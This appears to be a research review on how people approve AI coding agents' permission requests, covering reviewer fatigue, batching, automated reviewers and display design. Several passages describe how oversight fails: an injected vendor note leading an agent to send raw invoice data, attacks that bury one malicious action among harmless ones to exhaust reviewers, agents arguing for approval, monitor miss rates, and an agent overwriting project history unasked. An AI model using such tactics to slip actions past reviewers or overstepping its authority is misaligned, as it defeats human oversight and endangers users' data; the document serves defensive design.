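Smart Bear's numbers don't apply well to permission prompts, where a single command can delete a database and line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. A batch of forty shell commands may amount to forty lines of text, which a reviewer would finish in about five minutes at 500 lines an hour. But the Cisco study also led to the advice to spend at least five minutes on any review, even of one line. If each command counts as a separate review, the batch would take at least three hours and twenty minutes.

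The idea of a limited budget of effort is more likely to apply to batched approvals. It fits the view that people ration their effort, so a long queue lowers their attention from the first request. Comparing early and late requests in the same batch would miss this effect, so a researcher would have to put the same request at the same position in batches of different sizes.

The file-position effect may be weaker for separate prompts because each one requires at least a click, whereas someone reviewing a pull request can approve all of it after skimming the last file. The effect applies more directly to staged file changes that the user reviews at the end, since that is essentially code review.

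Reviewers of agent actions also see fewer problems than code reviewers do. In the Cisco sample, code reviewers found at least one defect in 39% of reviews, and two of the five files in Fregnan's experiment contained a defect. Harmful requests are much rarer in most approval queues, so the prevalence effect should be stronger there.

Separate prompts can turn an obvious problem into a delocalized one. Suppose an agent asks to copy a configuration file that contains a password, and eleven requests later asks to upload the folder containing the copy. Each request looks harmless, and the reviewer will see the danger only if she remembers the first when she reaches the second. The two steps would be much easier to connect if they appeared side by side in a single change.

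## People approving AI agents' actions one prompt after another

The most direct evidence on how people answer an agent's prompts comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in the post announcing that a second model would take over most approvals in Claude Code. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even early in a session. The evidence that they got worse after more prompts is weaker, because Anthropic left out details needed to interpret the decline.

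### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, whom its chart caption describes as developers, through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment created for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

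Just 143 testers refused, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one side stopped (800 for the automated reviewer and 6 for the testers), which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
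|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it let through, so they would have made a poor backup. If both had checked every command and either could stop it, together they would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone.

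This comparison counts only how many of the actions that should have been blocked each side did block, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported no false alarm rate from the study for either side.

The test also removed an advantage that people have on their own projects, where they know what they consented to. Anthropic found that for most of the dangerous actions an earlier version of the automated reviewer had missed, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. People also have to live with any damage to their own projects, whereas a paid tester in a practice environment has little to lose and may reasonably assume that nothing there matters. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual, so it's hard to say which way the setting biased the result overall. Anthropic still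 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Did the testers get worse?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognize, at least for a model. But each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

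That would matter less if Anthropic had randomized the command's position, but it does not say whether it did. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would mostly be the ones who clicked through quickly. For example, careful testers might refuse 20% of dangerous commands and quick ones 2%, wherever the command appears. If five in six of the early group were careful but only one in six of the late group, the refusal rates would be exactly 17% and 5%, although nobody's judgment had changed. Sorting that extreme is unlikely to explain the whole decline, but milder sorting could explain part of it.

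Anthropic also gives no group sizes or confidence intervals for the two figures. Two refusals among 40 late testers would give a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%, so the decline could be chance. Fifteen refusals among 300 would give the same rate but leave little doubt that the decline was real.

We can't tell what kind of decline this was without a false alarm rate. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers' false alarm rate early in a session was also 3%, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.9. If false alarms stayed at 3% while detection fell to 5%, d′ would drop to 0.2, and the late testers could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if false alarms fell to 0.5% over the same drop in detection, d′ would still be 0.9, and only the response threshold would have risen. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, approving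 without reading is a more natural explanation than either of these, provided that the testers cared about the outcome.

Even taken at face value, the decline explains few of the misses. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early in the session, so most of the misses had causes that were already present then. The rarity of such commands probably contributed, since people miss rare targets even when they are fresh. Some testers may also have been in the habit of clicking "allow" from their ordinary work.

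### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic's usage records suggest, but don't prove, that habitual approval is widespread. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in the figure Anthropic published in March 2026 and 97% in the one it published in August, so the share they refused more than halved. More habitual clicking could explain this, but so could better models or a change in who was still using manual approval.

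When most requests are safe, even a flawless reviewer approves nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore proves that people are missing harmful actions only if harmful requests outnumber refusals. People who refuse 3% of requests could be catching every harmful one if 1% are harmful, but at most 30% of them if 10% are harmful. Anthropic thinks that most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

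Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of the commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They probably do, since plans are easier to read, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer another approach, for example, without thinking the plan is dangerous. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were not what users wanted, both rejection rates would be right. The contrast does at least show that Claude Code users don't approve everything they are shown.

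As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. 5% of users had a rule that covered every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that can run almost anything, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Many of these users had evidently decided that the prompts weren't worth answering, which is a different problem from answering them badly.

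Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in their 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The user's review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action (a case could involve both). For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorizes whatever code the script contains. Even a fresh reviewer could miss that. These reports can't show how often review fails, because people seldom write about the commands they stopped.

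Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, so this comparison avoids the experiment's main weakness. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. The percentages could also differ because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

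### What developers report

Three academic studies from 2026 looked at permission decisions from other angles. None of them measured whether judgment changed with queue position.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

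About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is accurate, they check most carefully where it is most useful, and a high approval rate for routine commands would do little harm. But their answers conflict with Anthropic's result, because a clearly dangerous command should have stood out.

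The most likely explanation is that people overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than the survey suggests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in a way that would have exposed the defect. Reviewers may therefore not notice when they are getting worse.

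Salerno and colleagues conclude that when software learns from its users' past decisions, repeated approvals are poor evidence that a user wants the same action approved automatically, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

### Fewer prompts through standing rules

Some products let people set permissions in advance so they see fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that she was traveling.

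One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only ten prompts, including all seven for overreach, because a model had already approved eight of the necessary actions. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
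|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes some actions, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who decided every action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). Their gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment ended. The result was similar without them, though only 16 rule writers remained.

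The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Yan cannot explain the difference. Writing a rule may have made people feel protected, or those who chose "ask" may already have been more willing to say yes, since the comparison leaves out the actions that people had banned.

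Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not improve people's answers either. The group that saw ten blocked slightly less overreach than the group that saw all 18, even though a much larger share of its prompts deserved refusal. The difference is small enough to be chance. Eighteen prompts are also not much of a burden, since people spent only about two minutes and 20 seconds on all of them, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting 200 prompts to 100.

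Yan used two fixed orders for the actions and controlled for which one each person saw. The orders could not have shown an effect of queue position, because no overreach action moved more than three places between them. Approval depended heavily on what the assistant asked to do. Among people who decided every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved the public post. Many people would be glad of the phone call, so approving "overreach" was probably not always a mistake.

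### Showing people better evidence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better display helps people catch the hazard described in the previous section, which is spread over two requests that each look harmless. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

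Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about harmful actions. Twenty people used each of four displays. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third also included the user's original restrictions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around the action's consequence, stating for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the pooled decisions.

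| Display | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With better evidence, people were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and more inclined to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For hazards that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the rearranged display and 7 of 30 with the log.

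The gain came with slower decisions. At these speeds, forty decisions would take 11 minutes with the short description and 22 minutes with the best display. Hossain and colleagues included trial order in their statistical model but reported no estimate for it, and a run of 12 decisions is in any case short for detecting a decline in decision quality.

People in both experiments stopped far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. With the plainest display, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of the harmful actions, and Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the overreach when they decided every action. Half of the requests in the first experiment were harmful, and seven of the 18 actions in the second were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of prompts. The rarity of dangerous commands probably explains part of the gap. The experiments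 also drew participants' attention to the decision, because approving or denying actions was their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done.

### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the best measured of the possible reasons why people stop reading prompts. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports a field experiment in which 102 students downloaded and ranked Android apps from an online store every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on this list, so their mistakes can't be explained by not knowing the rules.

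At the start of the three weeks, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so a heavy workload did not cause the decline.

In the statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%, so 50 of them would reduce a student's chance of rejecting one from 87% to about 63%. With the changing warning, the same 50 would reduce it to about 79%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, which would also bring the student at 63% back to about 79%. The estimate for the break is very imprecise, with an interval that runs from no recovery to an almost fivefold rise in the odds.

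Some of the decline may have been sensible learning. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored the warning came to no harm and could conclude that it meant little. Varying the warning's appearance would not have changed that lesson, yet it cut the decline by about two thirds, so much of the decline seems to have come from the warning looking the same each time.

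The students saw so few warnings a day that the field experiment measured habituation over weeks rather than within a single queue. In a companion laboratory experiment, people in a brain scanner looked at 260 warnings a day for five days. Their brain activity and eye movements indicated that attention fell within each session and partly recovered by the next day. They did not have to decide whether to obey the warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how many dangerous requests they would have accepted.

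In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline among people who review code written by AI agents. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Line-by-line comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a backlog.

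Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation but concede that the agents' code may have improved. Their evidence doesn't settle the question. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but the same thing would happen if only the agents' code got better. Better code would also need fewer comments. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass. The change took place over months, and the study did not examine where each review fell within a sitting.

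*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment that randomized when a security message appeared in a series of routine notifications. The 600 participants sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue". After either the first or the fifteenth picture, chosen at random, a browser security message appeared instead, such as a website's request for their location. People who had already clicked through 14 notifications paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to choose the safe option, although the whole task took only about five minutes.

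Vance and colleagues concluded that the habit of dismissing notifications had carried over to the security message, and that it carried over more when the two looked alike. They ruled out tiredness as the reason by checking how some participants reacted to a picture of a yellow duck shown in place of the security message.

This is better evidence of a decline within one sitting than Anthropic's figures, because the design rules out that people who click quickly reached the later position more often. It doesn't show that making decisions wears people down, since the 14 notifications required no decision. Permission prompts require more thought than a score report, which may slow the habit. But they resemble one another more closely than a score report resembles a browser warning, because an agent's requests to delete a temporary file and to delete a database appear in the same box with the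 same buttons.

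## How to batch an agent's pending decisions

Nobody seems to have published a study that randomly assigns people to different batch sizes for approving an agent's actions, so advice on batching has to draw on code review, medical screening and short simulations. Simple arithmetic suggests that reviewers approve more harmful actions because they read carelessly from the start than because the queue is long.

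### Which actions reach a person

The usual advice is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers: the agent takes some actions on its own, notifies a person of others, and waits for approval of the rest. An automated check stops anything that breaks a policy before a reviewer sees it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft similarly argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people.

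According to Anthropic, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip review by a second model in Claude Code's auto mode. That model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Users can also add rules that always block certain actions. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineers at three companies describe what they still check themselves. One reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, another verifies every call that touches production systems, and a third won't let the agent send messages or emails unasked. These are customer stories on the vendor's blog, so they show what some teams find sensible but aren't evidence that it works.

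There is better evidence for treating irreversible actions separately. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares two systems on 102 dangerous runs by coding agents. The first let each command run, showed the agent which files had changed, and left the agent to undo any damage. The second judged a command's effects before making them permanent. Harm remained in 35.3% of runs under the first system, four times the share under the second. Some harm can't be undone, such as when an agent sends someone a password.

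Sending every action to a person can let more dangerous ones through than sending only some, because reviewers tire. Turan simulated a guard program that sends some of an agent's actions to a reviewer who becomes fatigued. With a reviewer who stays reliable for 25 reviews, the safest guard sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent everything, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If it sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack could succeed at all. Both results depend on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed.

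Nobody checks the harmful actions that a filter wrongly allows. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the automated reviewer's scope.

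### A queue of 120 actions with three harmful ones

Suppose several agents leave 120 pending actions for one person, and three of them, at random positions, are harmful. Assume that she detects harmful actions at the rates of Anthropic's testers, 17% for the first 50 and 5% after that. On average she catches

3 × (50 × 0.17 + 70 × 0.05) ÷ 120 = 0.3

harmful actions and misses 2.7. The table compares this with other arrangements.

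| Arrangement | Filter lets through | Reviewer lets through | Total missed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120, detection 17% then 5% | – | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| List of 20 that still has all three, detection 17% | 0 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| List of 20 from a filter that misses 17%, detection 17% | 0.51 | 2.07 | 2.58 |
| List of 20 from a filter that misses 81%, detection 17% | 2.43 | 0.47 | 2.90 |
| All 120, detection 75% throughout | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
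| All 120, detection 75% then 22% | – | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| List of 20 from a filter that misses 17%, detection 75% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Filter that misses 17% blocks what it flags, with no human review | 0.51 | – | 0.51 |

Cutting the list to 20 while keeping all three harmful actions in it prevents only 0.21 misses on average. Raising detection to 75% prevents 1.95, even if the list stays at 120. The low starting detection rate therefore causes far more misses than the decline over the list. Even at 75% detection, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the three gets through.

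These figures depend on several assumptions. Real attention probably fades gradually instead of dropping at the fifty-first item. The 17% and 5% came from different people, in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences. The 75% is about what Hossain and colleagues found with their best display, but half the requests in that study were harmful. Someone reviewing 120 requests with only three harmful ones would probably do worse.

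The length of the list matters more for a careful reviewer because her detection rate has further to fall. If it starts at 75% and falls in the same proportion as the testers' did, to 22%, the decline adds 0.93 misses. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, so all her misses come from the decline. With a capacity of 25, she would miss about 1.5 of the three in a batch of 120 and none in a batch of 20.

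A filter that shortens the list has to be fairly good to be worth using. If m is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, the careless reviewer's total is 2.49 + 0.51m, which is below 2.70 only when m is less than about 41%. The same limit applies to the careful reviewer if her detection drops from 75% to 22%, but if it doesn't drop, the filter only adds misses.

What happens after the filter flags an action matters more. If the filter blocks the action, 0.51 harmful actions get through on average. If it sends the action to the careless reviewer instead, she approves most of what it caught, and the average rises to 2.58. Blocking also stops few harmless actions if false alarms are as rare as Anthropic found. At a rate of 0.4%, the filter would wrongly stop about one in every two batches. The agent can often find another way to do its work. OpenAI reports that after its automated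 reviewer refuses an action, its coding agent, Codex, finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

A person may be most useful for answering questions that only she can settle. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and an agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model can identify overwriting history as dangerous, but only the user knows whether she meant to allow it.

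### How many actions per sitting

Yan's experiment comes closest to testing batch size. People who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18. The 10-prompt group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but a larger share of their prompts involved overreach, which may take longer to judge.

Limits from other fields don't establish how many decisions to put in a batch. The rule of 200 to 400 lines for code review has weak support and can't be converted into a number of commands, and English mammogram readers showed no clear loss of detection over 200 cases. Anthropic's figures suggest trouble by the fiftieth prompt, but 50 isn't a safe limit either, because five in six testers had already failed on the early prompts.

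A time budget is a more practical guide. People using Hossain and colleagues' best display took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, 20 actions take 11 minutes and 120 take 66. A reviewer who has only 11 minutes for all 120 must decide one every five and a half seconds, which is too fast to read the evidence. A short list therefore helps mainly because it leaves time for each item. Rahman and colleagues found that comments become sparser as code changes grow, which suggests that people do give each item less effort when there is more to review, though this evidence comes from code review.

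On that reasoning, batches of about 20 are defensible, but no experiment has shown that 20 works better than ten or 40. Splitting 120 actions into six batches still leaves the reviewer with 66 minutes of work. Splitting helps only if she comes back fresher after the breaks, or if she would otherwise have rushed.

### Which actions come first

The most consequential and least reversible actions should come first. One reason, separate from fatigue, is that people stop early. If a reviewer leaves after 30 items, the items still waiting should be the ones that matter least.

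The other reason is that reviewers' attention fades. In the 120-action example, moving all three harmful actions into the first 50 reduces expected misses by 0.21 for the careless reviewer and by 0.93 for the careful reviewer whose detection rate falls. The best experimental support is Fregnan and colleagues' finding that people caught more planted defects in the first file of a code change than in the last. This is only indirect evidence about approvals, because those reviewers were reading one connected change. Developers also dislike arbitrary order. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best for reviewing several files, and 63.9% worried that it could make them miss bugs.

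Sorting by risk works only as well as the risk score. A harmful action that looks routine will land near the bottom of the list, where the reviewer has learned to expect no problems. Designers can reduce this problem by moving a few randomly chosen low-scoring actions near the top. The reviewer then sees them while she is still paying close attention, and any she refuses show where the score was too low.

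The software should also keep each chain of actions together when sorting, rank it by its most dangerous step, and leave its steps in their original order. If sorting moves the copying of a password file further from the later upload, the danger is harder to notice. In the same survey, 66% of reviewers asked for features such as grouping by dependency.

### Grouping similar actions

A person can approve thirty deletions of temporary files in one decision. Wang and colleagues describe a research system, IsolateGPT, that bundles related operations into one decision while keeping each operation visible. This can remove many prompts without hiding anything, as long as the operations really are alike.

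A batch of decisions that look alike may include one that needs a different answer. *The Decision Packet* (2026) gives the example of a quarterly cleanup of old feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Most belong to finished experiments, but one is an emergency switch for stopping payments. It's normally off, so it looks as stale as the rest. A reviewer who approves the list because the flags are old would remove it too.

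Spot checks offer little protection against a harmful action hidden in a group. If one action in a group of 30 is harmful and the reviewer opens five at random, she has a one-in-six chance of seeing it. It is safer to group actions only when a program can verify that they match on everything that matters, such as the command, the folder, the recipient and whether they can be undone. Any action that differs on one of these gets its own decision, and so does anything irreversible. This advice rests on arithmetic and examples, and no experiment has measured how often people approve an action that doesn't match the rest of its group.

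Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing a single action and rejecting the agent's whole approach. If a reviewer decides that the agent shouldn't be migrating the database at all, she shouldn't have to refuse the next eleven steps one at a time. Withdrawing those steps together shortens the queue without reducing protection.

When a reviewer needs to compare actions, such as two requests to edit the same file that may conflict, the software can show them side by side so that she doesn't have to remember one while judging the other. Vigilance research gives this some indirect support, because some of the clearest losses of sensitivity occurred in rapid tasks where people compared each signal with a remembered standard.

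Evidence from approvals themselves is mixed. In 12-step workflows, participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 13 of 60 harmful requests when the display connected the relevant steps and 20 of 60 when it listed the steps in order. For hazards that depended on a chain of several steps, the connected display did no better than the list. The samples were small, and neither display placed two pending requests next to each other.

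### What each item shows

The content of each prompt has the most direct support of any design choice, because Hossain and colleagues measured approvals of harmful actions and found that they fell by more than half as the display improved. Their best version followed four rules:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't rely on her memory of it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes after approval.
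- State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps that led to it.
- Link that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show any gap in the evidence as a gap.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend that software make clear whether an action is reversible. They base this on interviews and a survey of practitioners, and didn't test whether it improves decisions.

A command's effects are more useful to see than the command itself because an agent can package the same harm in many ways. *Shall We Approve?* reports an automated test in which, without evidence of what a command did, harm got through in 4.2% of cases when it was inside a compiled program and 26.9% when it was inside a chain of scripts. With that evidence, the rate stayed between 4% and 15% for every kind of packaging.

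The agent shouldn't write the description of its own action. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't argue its way to an approval. Human reviewers need similar protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

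An independent program can also be wrong. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. The display would therefore give the reviewer no useful warning for about one violation in nine, and a reviewer who had come to trust it would probably approve the action.

Richer displays are also more work to use. On a 100-point scale of workload, participants rated the plainest display 27 and the best one 43. The study doesn't show whether the best display's advantage would last through a long batch.

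### When the agent should stop for a check

For a long task, a designer also has to decide how many steps the agent takes before someone checks its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, modeled this as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as booking travel and converting invoices. Most followed the same cycle:

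1. Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: tell the agent what to change.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onward.

The model calculates how long this cycle should take for every possible place to check. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In a simplified version where every step is alike, the expected time to finish the task is

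T(i, j) = c + p^(j−i)·V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1)(1−p)·[(m−i)d + f + (j−m+1)r + V(m−1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j at which the first mistake could occur. Here p is the chance that the agent gets a step right, c is the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step, f the time to explain a correction and r the time to redo one step. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step x. The second term covers the case in which everything up to step j is correct. The bracket adds up diagnosis, correction, redoing and the remaining work when the first mistake is at step m. A program starts from the end of the task, works backward, and for each i chooses the j that makes T smallest.

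The shopping task in Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows the trade-off. The agent got each of the eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so it completed the task without a mistake in only 34% of runs. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step one, redoing the work takes 160 seconds when the user checks only at the end and 80 seconds when she checks after step four. If it goes wrong at step eight, the earlier check takes her time without reducing the work to be redone.

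In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. As expected from the example, it saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to think about.

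This is good evidence that intermediate checks save time, but not that they catch more harm. The model assumes that a person who checks a wrong result always recognizes it, whether it's the first check or the tenth. But in the first study, even fresh users failed to find an existing mistake in five of 40 trials. Because the model also leaves out fading attention, it can't be used to work out how many checks are too many.

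Time is also the only loss in the model, and repeating the work can't make a leaked password secret again. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add other losses and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. For now, the model is best suited to work that an agent can repeat, such as edits to a staged copy of the files. An agent has to ask for approval before an irreversible action, however accurate it usually is.

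### When the reviewer should take a break

The evidence for scheduled breaks is mixed. In one old vigilance experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes reduced the decline in performance. But airport screeners did as well over an hour without breaks as with them, and Swedish nurses judged calls no differently before and after a break. No experiment has tested breaks during approvals.

A reviewer's pace may be a better sign of inattention than the number of items. Screeners' detection fell most when they worked fast, and nobody can read a long command in two seconds. When several answers in a row come faster than a person could read the items, software could delay the next one or save the remaining high-risk actions for another session. Slowing people down might not restore their judgment, since speed can be a symptom of inattention rather than its cause, but the delay would do little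 harm.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. It also recommends that whoever approves an agent's work not benefit from the approval. A developer who reviews her own coding agent benefits from approving its requests, because refusing one delays her own work.

Whatever the schedule, an agent shouldn't carry out an action if nobody answers its request for approval. AWS lists approval workflows with no timeout or fallback among common mistakes. When a request times out, the safe fallback is to refuse the action or pass it to another reviewer.

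### How to check that review works

A team needs to plant test items among the real ones, as airports do, to find out whether its reviewers catch harmful actions. It can create the test items safely with Anthropic's method, which swaps only the text on the screen.

Suppose a team wants to know whether its own reviewers' detection falls from 17% early in a batch to 5% after 50 items. It could prepare batches of 70 real requests and replace one in each batch with a dangerous command. Before the sitting, a program would choose at random whether that command goes somewhere in positions 6 to 15 or positions 56 to 65. The number of seeded items needed at each position is

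n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² ÷ (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.17, p₂ is 0.05 and p̄ is their average, 0.11. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 106 early items and 106 late ones, or 212 sittings. For a 90% chance, the total rises to 282. Ten reviewers who each did one such sitting a day would need about a month for the smaller number.

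Smaller declines take much more data to detect. Telling 75% from 65% requires about 330 seeded items at each position. Fregnan and colleagues calculated before their experiment that 92 participants could detect an odds ratio of 1.5. But by the formula above, telling 50% from 60%, an odds ratio of 1.5, takes nearly 390 people in each group. So it isn't surprising that they couldn't confirm an effect for their second defect, where the odds ratio was 1.44.

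Each reviewer should do many sittings, with some test items placed early and some late, so that the analysis can compare early and late decisions by the same person instead of comparing quick people with careful ones. The analysis then has to account for repeated measurements of each person. Every batch should be the same length, and the team should report how many people stopped before reaching a late test item. Reviewers shouldn't be told whether they caught a test item until the sitting ends, because someone who has just caught one will look harder at the next request.

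The team should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. Over 212 sittings, each ten-position window would contain about 2,000 harmless requests. If reviewers refuse 3% of them early in a sitting and 0.5% late, the counts would be about 60 and ten, a difference too large to be chance. With these counts and the detection rates, the team could distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a rise in the response threshold, which isn't possible with Anthropic's figures.

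A third group is needed to test the effect of batch size. Its reviewers would get batches of 20, with the seeded item in positions 6 to 15, and would know the length of each batch before they started. If they catch more seeded items than reviewers do at the same positions in batches of 70, a long queue lowers attention from the start. Comparing early and late items in the long batches then measures the decline separately. The experiment would take 106 sittings per group, or 318 in total, and would detect only differences about as large as the one between 17% and 5%.

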